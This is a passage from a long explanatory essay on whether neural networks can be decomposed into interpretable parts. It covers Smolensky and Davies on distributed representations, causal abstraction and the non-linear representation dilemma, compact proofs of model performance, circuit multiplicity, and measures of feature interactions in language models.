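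Smolensky (1988) replied that distributed networks do have constituents, but only approximate ones that vary with context. Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined doing this in a network whose units stand for simple properties. The subtraction leaves active units for hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid with a flat top surface and brown liquid touching porcelain. This pattern represents coffee as it is in a cup. Doing the same with a can, a tree or a man would leave a different pattern, since ground coffee in a can, for example, is neither hot nor liquid. The unit for brown liquid touching porcelain represents a property of the cup and coffee together, not of either alone.

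An AND gate does the same job in every circuit and a stone weighs the same in every heap, whereas a network's pattern for a concept can change with context. This rules out a dictionary that gives each pattern one fixed meaning, but it allows a description with a rule for how patterns change. Attention layers supply such a rule when they adjust the representation of "bank" to suit the words around it. How much a rule helps depends on how regular the changes are. If a thousand concepts and a thousand contexts combine in a regular way, about two thousand patterns and one rule could cover every case. If every combination is peculiar, a complete description needs a million patterns. Smolensky expected some regularity, since he thought that the patterns for coffee in different contexts have a family resemblance and that this explains why a network treats them alike.

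Lowney cites the dimension shift, the mismatch between people's concepts and a network's processing, as a reason why nobody can reduce a network to its parts, but Smolensky meant it as an account of how to do so. In his account, an accurate explanation of intuitive behaviour has to describe the individual units, as physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. A description in everyday concepts is only an approximation, as classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics. The dimension shift does count against explanations that use only everyday concepts, and so against any interpretability method that assumes each direction in a network matches a word people already have.

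### Parts that cannot be separated

Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* describes "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building of well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. If temperatures differ at the start, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in hours, but the rooms take days. For the first few hours, we can treat each room as if the others did not exist. After that, we need only the average temperature of each room to work out how the others will change.

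William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) contrasts such systems with *integrated* ones, in which feedback makes the work of each part depend on the organisation of the whole. The pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar rises, and the insulin then lowers it. Someone who studied the pancreas only outside the body would miss its role in this loop. Physiologists still explain blood sugar by describing the organs and the loop that connects them. Integration of this kind rules out explaining a system by studying each part in isolation, but researchers can study the parts in place by changing one and watching the rest.

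William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon took a more radical view in 1990. They trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false, and a second to judge the same sixteen and one more. They could not find any part of the second network that held the additional statement, because every weight helped to store all the statements. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored statement caused a particular answer.

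Smolensky describes a similar effect in a model of how children learn past tenses. The connections that produce "went" also store every other verb the model has learned. They produce "went" correctly while the model has learned only a few verbs, most of them irregular. When it learns many regular verbs, the same connections start to produce "goed", and only long practice restores "went".

If this sharing were complete, so that changing one thing a network does always changed everything else, analysis by parts would fail, because no part would have a separate function. But shared weights or neurons do not prove that the sharing is complete. Suppose a network stores two quantities, *p* and *q*, in two neurons with activations *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Changing either neuron alone disturbs both quantities, yet adding the same amount to both neurons changes *p* and leaves *q* unchanged. The quantities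 are separable as directions in the space of activations, though not as neurons. In superposition the directions overlap and the separation is imperfect, so the useful question is how much an intervention on one direction disturbs the others. For this reason, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, treat decomposability as a matter of degree, and say that only attempts to decompose particular networks can determine the degree.

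### Whether one cause lies behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies argued in 1990 that networks with distributed representations lack the causal structure needed for tacit knowledge. He did not mean what Polanyi meant by the term. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody has written the rule into it but some structure inside it does the rule's work. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, explains Davies's three conditions with the example of a network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin:

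1. The inputs and outputs stand for something, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris.
2. A single mechanism is involved whenever the network says where the Eiffel Tower is, however someone phrases the sentence. Davies called this causal systematicity.
3. All inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers without meeting the second condition. An intervention can tell the two networks apart. If there is a common mechanism, changing it changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised sentence affects only that sentence. This answers an objection that W. V. Quine raised against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who explained speech by rules that speakers cannot state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's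 behaviour guides it.

Davies bases his denial on the dimension shift. If the pattern for coffee differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", then no single property is common to all inputs about coffee. The third condition then fails, which removes the reason to expect a common mechanism.

Budding replies that the third condition is too strict, and that it is enough for a language model to place inputs with similar meanings close together, because the model can then process them in similar ways. Closeness does not guarantee this, since a small difference in input can push a ReLU unit across its threshold and change what happens next. But transformers do better on Davies's own terms than Budding suggests. Their first step turns a given token into the same list of numbers whatever surrounds it, and attention adds the context later. All sentences containing the words "Eiffel Tower"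 therefore share exactly the same numbers for those words at the first step, though a paraphrase that avoids the name does not.

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on language models including GPT-J. They corrupted a model's activations until it gave a wrong answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most rewordings of the sentence and left most unrelated facts alone. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it.

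This is evidence against the view that it makes no sense to single out one stored fact as a cause, at least for this model. It does not show that the fact is stored in one place, and it may be spread over several layers. Budding reports that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) edited other layers and succeeded about as often, so the layer where an edit works may not be the layer where the model stores the fact. Some edits also disturbed unrelated answers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

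If Budding is right, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense makes a network easier to analyse, since it consists of mechanisms that researchers can find and change. She contrasts this with a stronger sense, in which a structure guides behaviour but nobody could describe its meaning even in principle. Critics of decomposition need examples of the stronger kind, which are hard to establish because a structure that we cannot describe in everyday words may be describable in technical ones. Kästner and Crook note that researchers have already borrowed "motif" from systems biology for patterns of connection that recur across a network.

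### Properties that only the whole has

A property may also be holistic in that it appears only in a higher-level description. *Metaphysical and scientific approaches to emergence* (2012) cites Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that will not pass through a round hole. The peg's sides are 15/16 of an inch long, so its diagonal is about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the one-inch hole. The physics of the peg's atoms explains why the peg is rigid, but whether it fits depends on sizes and shapes, and the result would be the same for a wooden or steel peg.

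The half adder is similar. Neither gate adds, and addition would not appear in a full record of the circuit's voltages. To say that the circuit adds, we have to treat its two outputs as the digits of one number. Engineers could build the same adder from relays instead of transistors. But we still explain how it adds in terms of parts, the two gates and their wiring, just as we explain the peg in terms of its sides and diagonal. A higher-level property therefore rules out an explanation in purely low-level terms, as Polanyi held about watches, but not one that uses higher-level parts.

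### The complex-systems case against mechanistic interpretability

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott combine several of these claims. Their central argument has four steps:

1. Complex systems have huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and have properties that a few of the same components would lack.
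2. Scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule of the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. Large AI models are complex systems, and their complexity is what makes them capable.
4. So researchers should start with high-level properties of AI models and not with neurons and circuits.

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to be very short. They also argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Any short explanation will also leave out rare cases, where many risks lie.

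The second step is true, but it supports choosing a suitable level of analysis, not abandoning parts. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into grid boxes and calculate what each exchanges with its neighbours. Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, the argument from size is weaker against explanations of particular tasks. Such explanations can also predict rare cases, as the account of the bracket circuit did for long lists.

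Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that organisation matters more than individual components. This robustness is also evidence against complete causal inseparability, since removing a layer from a completely inseparable system would change everything it does. But it makes ablation harder to interpret. If two layers do the same job, removing either one changes little, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

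Their strongest evidence is a series of disappointing results. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they proved worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These results suggest that an explanation may hold only for the inputs on which researchers found it. A 2020 study also found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's answer, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers.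 This is weaker evidence against analysis by parts, because saliency maps don't divide a network into parts.

Kästner and Crook reach the opposite conclusion about how to understand a whole. They use "holistic" for explanations that capture the entire functional structure of a trained model, and argue that only a mechanistic approach can provide them. Other methods explain one decision at a time, for example by listing the input features that most affected it, and such lists do not explain how the model works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label saying "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary tests had not predicted this, and pointing out that the label mattered does not explain why it did. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the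 mistake and made others like it predictable.

Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five layers and about 50,000 weights. They tested whether its neurons respond to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, and found that changing the colour or filling in the shape made no difference. One of them then followed the explanation to write the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls this step *recomposition*. It comes after decomposing a system and locating each function in some part of it. Recomposition is a strong check on the claim that analysis destroys what it studies, because if the analysis had lost something essential, the hand-written circuit should not work.

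The curve circuit is a small part of one image model, so it is better evidence that mechanistic research can explain some of a network's organisation than that only mechanistic research can explain the whole. Kästner and Crook themselves say that the approach takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Kästner and Crook count this as mechanistic interpretability, because its patterns are parts with a function. The two sides still disagree about which parts to use and how far researchers need to break them down.

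### Whether there is one true decomposition

Many interpretability researchers write as if each network had a single correct set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, speak of carving networks at their joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption and discuss *feature splitting*, in which a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one feature found by a smaller one with several more specific features. Researchers who expect a single correct set see this as a failure, because they have no principled way to choose between the two sets of features. Williams and colleagues suggest that both sets could be right at different levels of detail.

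They draw on biology, where a mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of a reflex, but it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more real than the other. They also use this point to answer the charge that interpretability is reductionist, since a mechanistic explanation need not favour the lowest level. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. Someone who wants to control a network's outputs may need to divide it into different parts from someone who wants to detect deception.

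Pluralism makes the four claims less threatening, because a network that resists one decomposition may allow another. But it does not make all decompositions that give the right outputs equally good. We can also build a half adder from five NAND gates, each of which is off only when both of its inputs are on. One of these gates contributes to both the sum digit and the carry digit, so the circuit has no separate XOR and AND gates. The two-gate description still gives the right output for every input, and is better for someone who only wants to know what the circuit computes. But if the shared gate breaks and stays on, the circuit gives 1 + 1 = 1, with both digits wrong. The two-gate description implies that a single broken gate can spoil only one digit, so a repairer who relied on it would look for two faults.

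## How to tell whether a formal explanation has lost something

Someone who describes the five-NAND half adder as an XOR gate and an AND gate gets every output right but misdescribes the wiring. Researchers who explain neural networks can make the same mistake, and they have developed several ways to check for it.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a stricter standard, *explanatory faithfulness*, as a match between the steps of the explanation and the network's internal steps. To test for it, a researcher needs an explanation detailed enough to run, so that its predicted activations for each layer can be compared with the network's real activations on a stated set of inputs. The closer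 they are, the more faithful the explanation.

The formula a + b − 2ab gives the same outputs as the XOR network on the four on/off inputs, but it does not explain how the network produces them. A description of what the two hidden units compute and how the output unit combines their results does both.

Comparing activations layer by layer has a weakness. Engineers can often spread one computation over several layers or squeeze several layers into one, and some circuits cross many layers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the researcher choose how to divide the network into parts. It requires *compositional faithfulness*, meaning that someone who has only the explanation of a part can reconstruct what that part does, to within a chosen tolerance. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is accurate but fails this test,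 because nobody could reconstruct what the part does from that description.

If every reconstruction is exact, connecting them in the original way reproduces the whole network, so a compositionally faithful explanation is also faithful in the other two senses. If some error is allowed, this is less certain, because small errors can build up as one part feeds another.

### What an explanation leaves to be corrected

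Gauderis and colleagues also offer a way to count what an explanation has lost:

L(network) = L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

Here L is a length in bits, and "network" means the function that the network computes. The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the exact function from the explanation. The equation comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, under which the best model of some data is the one with the shortest total length of model and corrections.

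We can score an explanation of the mixed function 2a + 3b + 4ab, where each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on), by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose that each term takes 6 bits, 2 to specify which inputs it contains and 4 to specify its coefficient. The full formula then takes 18 bits and needs no corrections. Without the last term, the explanation takes only 12 bits, but it predicts 5 instead of 9 when both inputs are on. The correction "when both are on, add 4" takes 2 bits to specify the case and 4 to specify the amount, which brings the total back to 18. The total therefore doesn't show whether the interaction is in the explanation or in the corrections.

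The form of the correction is more informative than the number of errors. Suppose a function has sixteen on/off inputs and only two of them, a and b, have any effect. If the formula 2a + 3b omits a term for a and b being on together, it is wrong on 16,384 of the 65,536 possible input combinations, but one short rule, the missing term, corrects them all. Other errors follow no pattern and can be corrected only by listing the cases. If a short rule corrects an explanation, the explanation left out structure that it could have included.

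Gauderis and colleagues fix a tolerance for error and look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of minimising the total. They can do this because researchers know exactly what a network computes, whereas a statistician has only noisy data. The choice of tolerance then matters a great deal. Suppose that predictions may be off by up to 2. The mixed function's outputs are 0, 2, 3 and 9. The formula 3a + 4b gives 0, 3, 4 and 7, which is close enough, and it contains no interaction. The formula 3b + 6ab gives 0, 0, 3 and 9, which also passes, and it has an interaction but no separate effect of *a*. No formula with a single term passes, so these two are equally short and as short as an explanation can be, yet they differ on whether the inputs interact.

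Averaging can hide an interaction too. Suppose 2a + 3b is off by 4 when *a* and *b* are both on, and exact otherwise. If both are on in only one input out of ten thousand, the average error is 0.0004. Gauderis and colleagues let the researcher choose the inputs on which to measure errors, so a researcher who wants to know what two features do jointly has to include inputs that contain both.

Complexity is harder to measure than error because it depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues split complexity into the complexity of describing the parts and their wiring, which a program can estimate, and the complexity of relating the parts to human concepts, which varies from person to person. Rewriting a network more compactly helps only if it reduces the first by more than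 it increases the second. They expect this to happen often because they think people would often recognise the regularities a network uses. Their theorems do not depend on this conjecture, which is close to what Lowney denies when he says that people's concepts do not fit a network's processing.

### How causal abstraction tests the internal steps

Measuring the distance between two sets of activations does not show what the activations do. *Causal abstraction* is a method for testing whether a network carries out the steps of a proposed algorithm, by changing a step in both and checking that the results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that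 both match or both differ. With on/off inputs, the test goes as follows:

1. Write an algorithm with named intermediate variables. Here B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.
2. Assign each variable to a part of the network. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which two hidden units compute ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Both are zero when the last two inputs match, so these units stand for B₂. Another pair of units stands for B₁.
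3. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, such as 1, 1, 1, 1. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
4. Run them on a second input, such as 1, 1, 1, 0, where the last pair differs. Copy the value of B₂ from this run into the first run of the algorithm, whose answer changes to "no". Copy the activations of the two units in the same way, and see whether the network's answer also changes to "no".
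5. Repeat this with many inputs and every variable. The share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

This is a stricter test than comparing outputs, since a network that had merely memorised all sixteen answers might fail it.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply a *map* to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the map. In the earlier example of two neurons that store *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, a map that adds and subtracts them would separate *p* from *q*. They usually find the map by training it until the network's answers after each swap agree with the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the activation space revealed a match.

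Using a map, we can also attribute to a network a step that it does not obviously take. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores B₁ and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without storing B₂. But B₁ and the final answer agree exactly when the last two inputs match, so a map that compares B₁ with the answer recovers B₂, and the algorithm fits perfectly. Changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone then requires altering how the circuit computes its answer as well as the stored value. Many people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the last pair.

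### With a free choice of map, everything matches

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. Under certain assumptions, if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is, and that no layer gives two different inputs the same activations. It also assumes that in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models, but note that some could fail.

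If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and output activations that make the network give that answer. Such a map works like a lookup table, and it performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

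Their experiments show that trained maps can behave similarly. On the pairs task, with lists of numbers in place of on/off inputs, linear maps (such as rotations) matched the two-comparison algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. Maps made from a small reversible neural network matched it almost perfectly in every layer. They reached more than 80% even on a network with random weights.

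Another test gave language models sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map between model and algorithm, the match was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models had learned nothing and so contained no algorithm to find. Linear maps were more informative. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only late in training, and their success roughly followed the model's performance.

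A perfect match between a formal explanation and a network proves little unless the researcher limits the form of the map between them, and any such limit is an assumption about how networks encode things. A researcher who maps variables only to groups of neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons. One who allows only linear maps assumes that networks store variables along directions, and will miss any stored differently. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that store sequences in a form that linear maps cannot separate. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the language models they studied, but admit that they cannot justify this formally, and recommend deciding case by case.

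### The reply from prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition of computing, almost any physical object would run almost any program. They are willing to keep a loose definition when the claim is only that a network implements an algorithm. Even a contrived map gives some control, since it identifies which changes to the activations will have the effects the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network.

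Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should help people predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she does it by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm does not describe her ability in general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that explanations of language models can also help with prediction. In a 2025 study, researchers used linear maps to locate variables in models. These variables helped to predict whether the models would succeed on altered versions of a task, where other methods of prediction can fail. For example, an altered version might state a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

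The names experiment supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, the match broke down, as one would expect of a lookup table. But Geiger and colleagues go too far when they suggest that Sutter and colleagues could not train the maps they had proved to exist. Training failed for only one of the three algorithms for the pairs task, the one that merely copies the first object, where the result stayed near 50%.

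The reply improves on an assumption about encoding by replacing it with a test, but the test is never complete, because a map may work on all the new inputs a researcher tries and fail on others. Geiger and colleagues also concede that the right limits on maps may differ between kinds of system and task. Their proposal for judging whether an explanation has lost something amounts to checking which of its predictions are wrong.

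### Proofs as a grade for explanations

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (a task they call Max-of-K). Each model had one layer with a single attention head, and on average they answered 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences correctly. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, so nearly all the attention goes to the largest one, which the head then copies to the output.

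Gross and colleagues used this description to prove that the models' accuracy is at least a certain figure. Wherever the description left something out, the proof had to assume the worst, as if the missing part always took the value that did most harm. The guaranteed accuracy therefore falls if the explanation leaves out something important. They wrote 102 such proof strategies and measured how much arithmetic each took to check:

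| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the head's choice of number and its copying separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some quantities barely vary | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, so a tight guarantee is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is short. Among proofs of similar length, the tighter guarantee indicates the better explanation. For example, the guarantee halves if a proof ignores that some quantities barely vary. Gross and colleagues also compared the 151 models. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. Models that fitted this description more closely tended to have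 tighter guarantees, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 40% of the variation in tightness.

Gross and colleagues also met an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. A simplified version of the final product had only a small error. When they simplified each table before multiplying, however, the proof had to allow for all the errors reinforcing one another, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. For example, the product of four factors that are each off by 10% can be off by 46% if all the errors point the same way, while errors in random directions would typically produce about 20%. The gap would be far larger in a network with many layers. Gross and colleagues speculate that there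 is often no short reason, which people could understand, why such errors fail to build up. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving limits on the worst one.

A guarantee may therefore be loose because the explanation is missing part of the mechanism, and so has lost something that needed explaining. But the guarantee may also be loose when the explanation covers the whole mechanism, if we haven't proved that the small leftovers are noise that cancels out.

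### Loss that nobody can avoid

A formal explanation that is significantly simpler than its model always loses something, because it must give a different output on at least one input. Rao (2025) proves this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, and Cheng cites the theorem. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, and defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function and have the same complexity, so the explanation would not be simpler.

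"Simpler" here refers to the length of the shortest program that computes a function, not to the number of weights. A network that performs modular addition may have many thousands of weights, but a very short program computes the same function, so a one-line formula can explain its outputs perfectly. Rao states a separate theorem that a function of low complexity has an equally simple explanation with no error. For a large language model, nobody knows the length of the shortest program, and no general method exists for finding it. The theorem that a simpler explanation must make mistakes also concerns only outputs, and it guarantees only that there is at least one mistake. Rao adds that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler and still be accurate there, which fits researchers' success in explaining particular tasks.

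A formal explanation may inevitably lose something without losing what critics complain of. Suppose a network has forty on/off inputs, including a and b, and computes 2a + 3b + 4ab, except on a thousand input combinations for which it has memorised arbitrary answers. The formula 2a + 3b + 4ab is wrong on at most a thousand of about a trillion possible combinations. Since the exceptions follow no pattern, no explanation much shorter than a list of them could get them all right. The formula 2a + 3b is wrong on about a quarter of all combinations, and adding 4ab would correct nearly all of those errors. Rao's theorem applies to both formulas, but only the second loses the way the network integrates its inputs, which its author could have avoided.

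To show that formal explanations discard holistic features, then, a critic has to show that the errors concern the joint effects of the inputs and that no short addition would correct them, not just cite the theorem or point to errors. Both conditions could hold. The joint effects in a real network might be as irregular as the memorised answers in the example, or as the facts about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording describe. The unavoidable loss would then also be a loss of what is to be explained. Whether networks are like this depends on how many of their interactions matter and how regular these are, and Rao's theorem does not determine either.

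### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations of the same network can pass a good test equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on functions of on/off inputs and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that could be matched to the same network by causal abstraction. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

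Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same thing in five real language models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, a model given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again should output D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture as a control. For each model and condition, a standard program searched for a circuit three times by deleting every connection that made little difference to the output, which produced 75 circuits.

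The differences between circuits for different bands were weak evidence that the models had separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because two runs of the search on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared on average about 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits did nothing by themselves. When the researchers added them to the connections common to all the bands, they helped on other bands between 81% and 97% as much as on the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. They conclude that the search picks one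 of many equivalent circuits more or less by chance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same tests clearly showed that the two tasks relied on different components. The results for copying are therefore not due to insensitive tests, at least for differences between connections. The researchers did not look for differences in how the models treat individual positions in the text or in the features inside a component.

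A circuit can seem complete because the researchers testing it have left much of the rest of the network running. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that appears in the circuit, including connections that the search for the circuit had deleted. In one study, this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

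Ablation alone often cannot decide between rival explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same effect can fit different accounts of what a part does. When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, so the change in output reflects that compensation as well as what the head does. Neuroscientists have met this problem in zebra finches. Silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly which operation a part performs, then testing the predictions that follow for other parts of the network.

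Rival explanations often share the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections common to every condition contained between 85% and 100% of the well-known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the previous word, and others use their output to find the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and copy what followed. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that circuits have kept the same algorithm during training while the components that carry it out changed, and that separately trained sparse autoencoders find different individual features but span much the same region of activation space. Two circuits with different connections may therefore both have kept the mechanism, and comparing their parts would not reveal this.

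## How much of a network's behaviour depends on interactions between features

Since early 2025, several research groups have measured the size and number of interactions between features in language models. These two quantities largely determine whether a short explanation can include the interactions. The reported percentages are easy to misread, because the same interaction can look large on one scale and small on another.

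### One interaction on two scales

The rule for the interaction of two inputs, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), extends to any set of parts. Mathematicians call it inclusion and exclusion. Start with the output when every part in the set is on, subtract each output with one part off, add each output with two parts off, and keep alternating until all the parts are off. For three parts this gives

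f(1,1,1) − f(1,1,0) − f(1,0,1) − f(0,1,1) + f(1,0,0) + f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,1) − f(0,0,0),

which is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pair interactions. For example, if a safe opens only when three people turn their keys, no key or pair of keys has any effect without the others, and the three-way interaction is 1. The number of parts in the set is the interaction's *order*. A network usually has other parts too, and the interaction can change with their settings, so researchers average over them.

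Researchers express the importance of interactions as a single number, the share of the variance in a network's outputs that the closest additive formula misses. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mixed function, 2a + 3b + 4ab, outputs 0, 2, 3 and 9, which have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 11.25. The closest additive formula is −1 + 4a + 5b.

| Inputs on | Output | Sum of separate effects | Closest additive formula | Its error |
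|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Only *a* | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Only *b* | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Both | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The formula is off by 1 in every case, so its mean squared error is 1, which leaves 1/11.25 of the variance, or about 9%, unexplained. But when both inputs are on, the interaction supplies 4 of the 9 units of output, or 44%.

The figures differ because they are based on different measures of the inputs' separate effects. The 44% starts from the case where neither input is on and credits each input only with what it does alone, which is 2 for *a* and 3 for *b*. The 9% comes from the closest additive formula, which uses average effects. Since *a* adds 2 when *b* is off and 6 when *b* is on, its average effect is 4, and by the same reasoning the average effect of *b* is 5. These averages include part of the interaction, so the formula is off by 1 in each of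 the four cases instead of by 4 in one case. Squaring reduces the figure further, because an error of 1 is about 30% of the outputs' standard deviation of 3.35, and the square of 30% is 9%. The 44% is therefore the right figure for explaining the output of 9, and the 9% is right for judging how well an additive formula can predict all four outputs.

We can also write the mixed function as 3.5 ± 2 ± 2.5 ± 1. The first sign is plus if *a* is on, the second if *b* is on, and the third if *a* and *b* are both on or both off. The squares of 2, 2.5 and 1 add up to the variance, 11.25. Ma and colleagues prove that variance splits this way, into separate effects and interactions of each order, whenever every part is on or off independently of the others.

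For XOR, the closest additive formula always gives one half, which is just the mean, so it misses 100% of the variance.

These calculations treat all combinations of inputs as equally common. If each input is on only 1% of the time, the share of variance that an additive formula misses falls to about 1% for the mixed function and 2% for XOR, although the interactions are still 4 and −2. The share of variance, like an average error, can therefore hide an interaction when the combinations that reveal it are rare.

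### Sixteen features at a time

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published a test of whether the effects of SAE features on a model's behaviour add up:

1. Run a model on a prompt, record the activations at one layer and one token, and pick the 16 SAE features that are most active there.
2. Choose a random subset of the 16 to keep, and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave everything else in the activations as it was, including whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.
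3. Run the remaining layers and record one number that measures a behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct form of a verb to the incorrect one.
4. Do this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. Fit an additive formula, which has 17 coefficients, to 256 of them, and test its predictions on the other 128.
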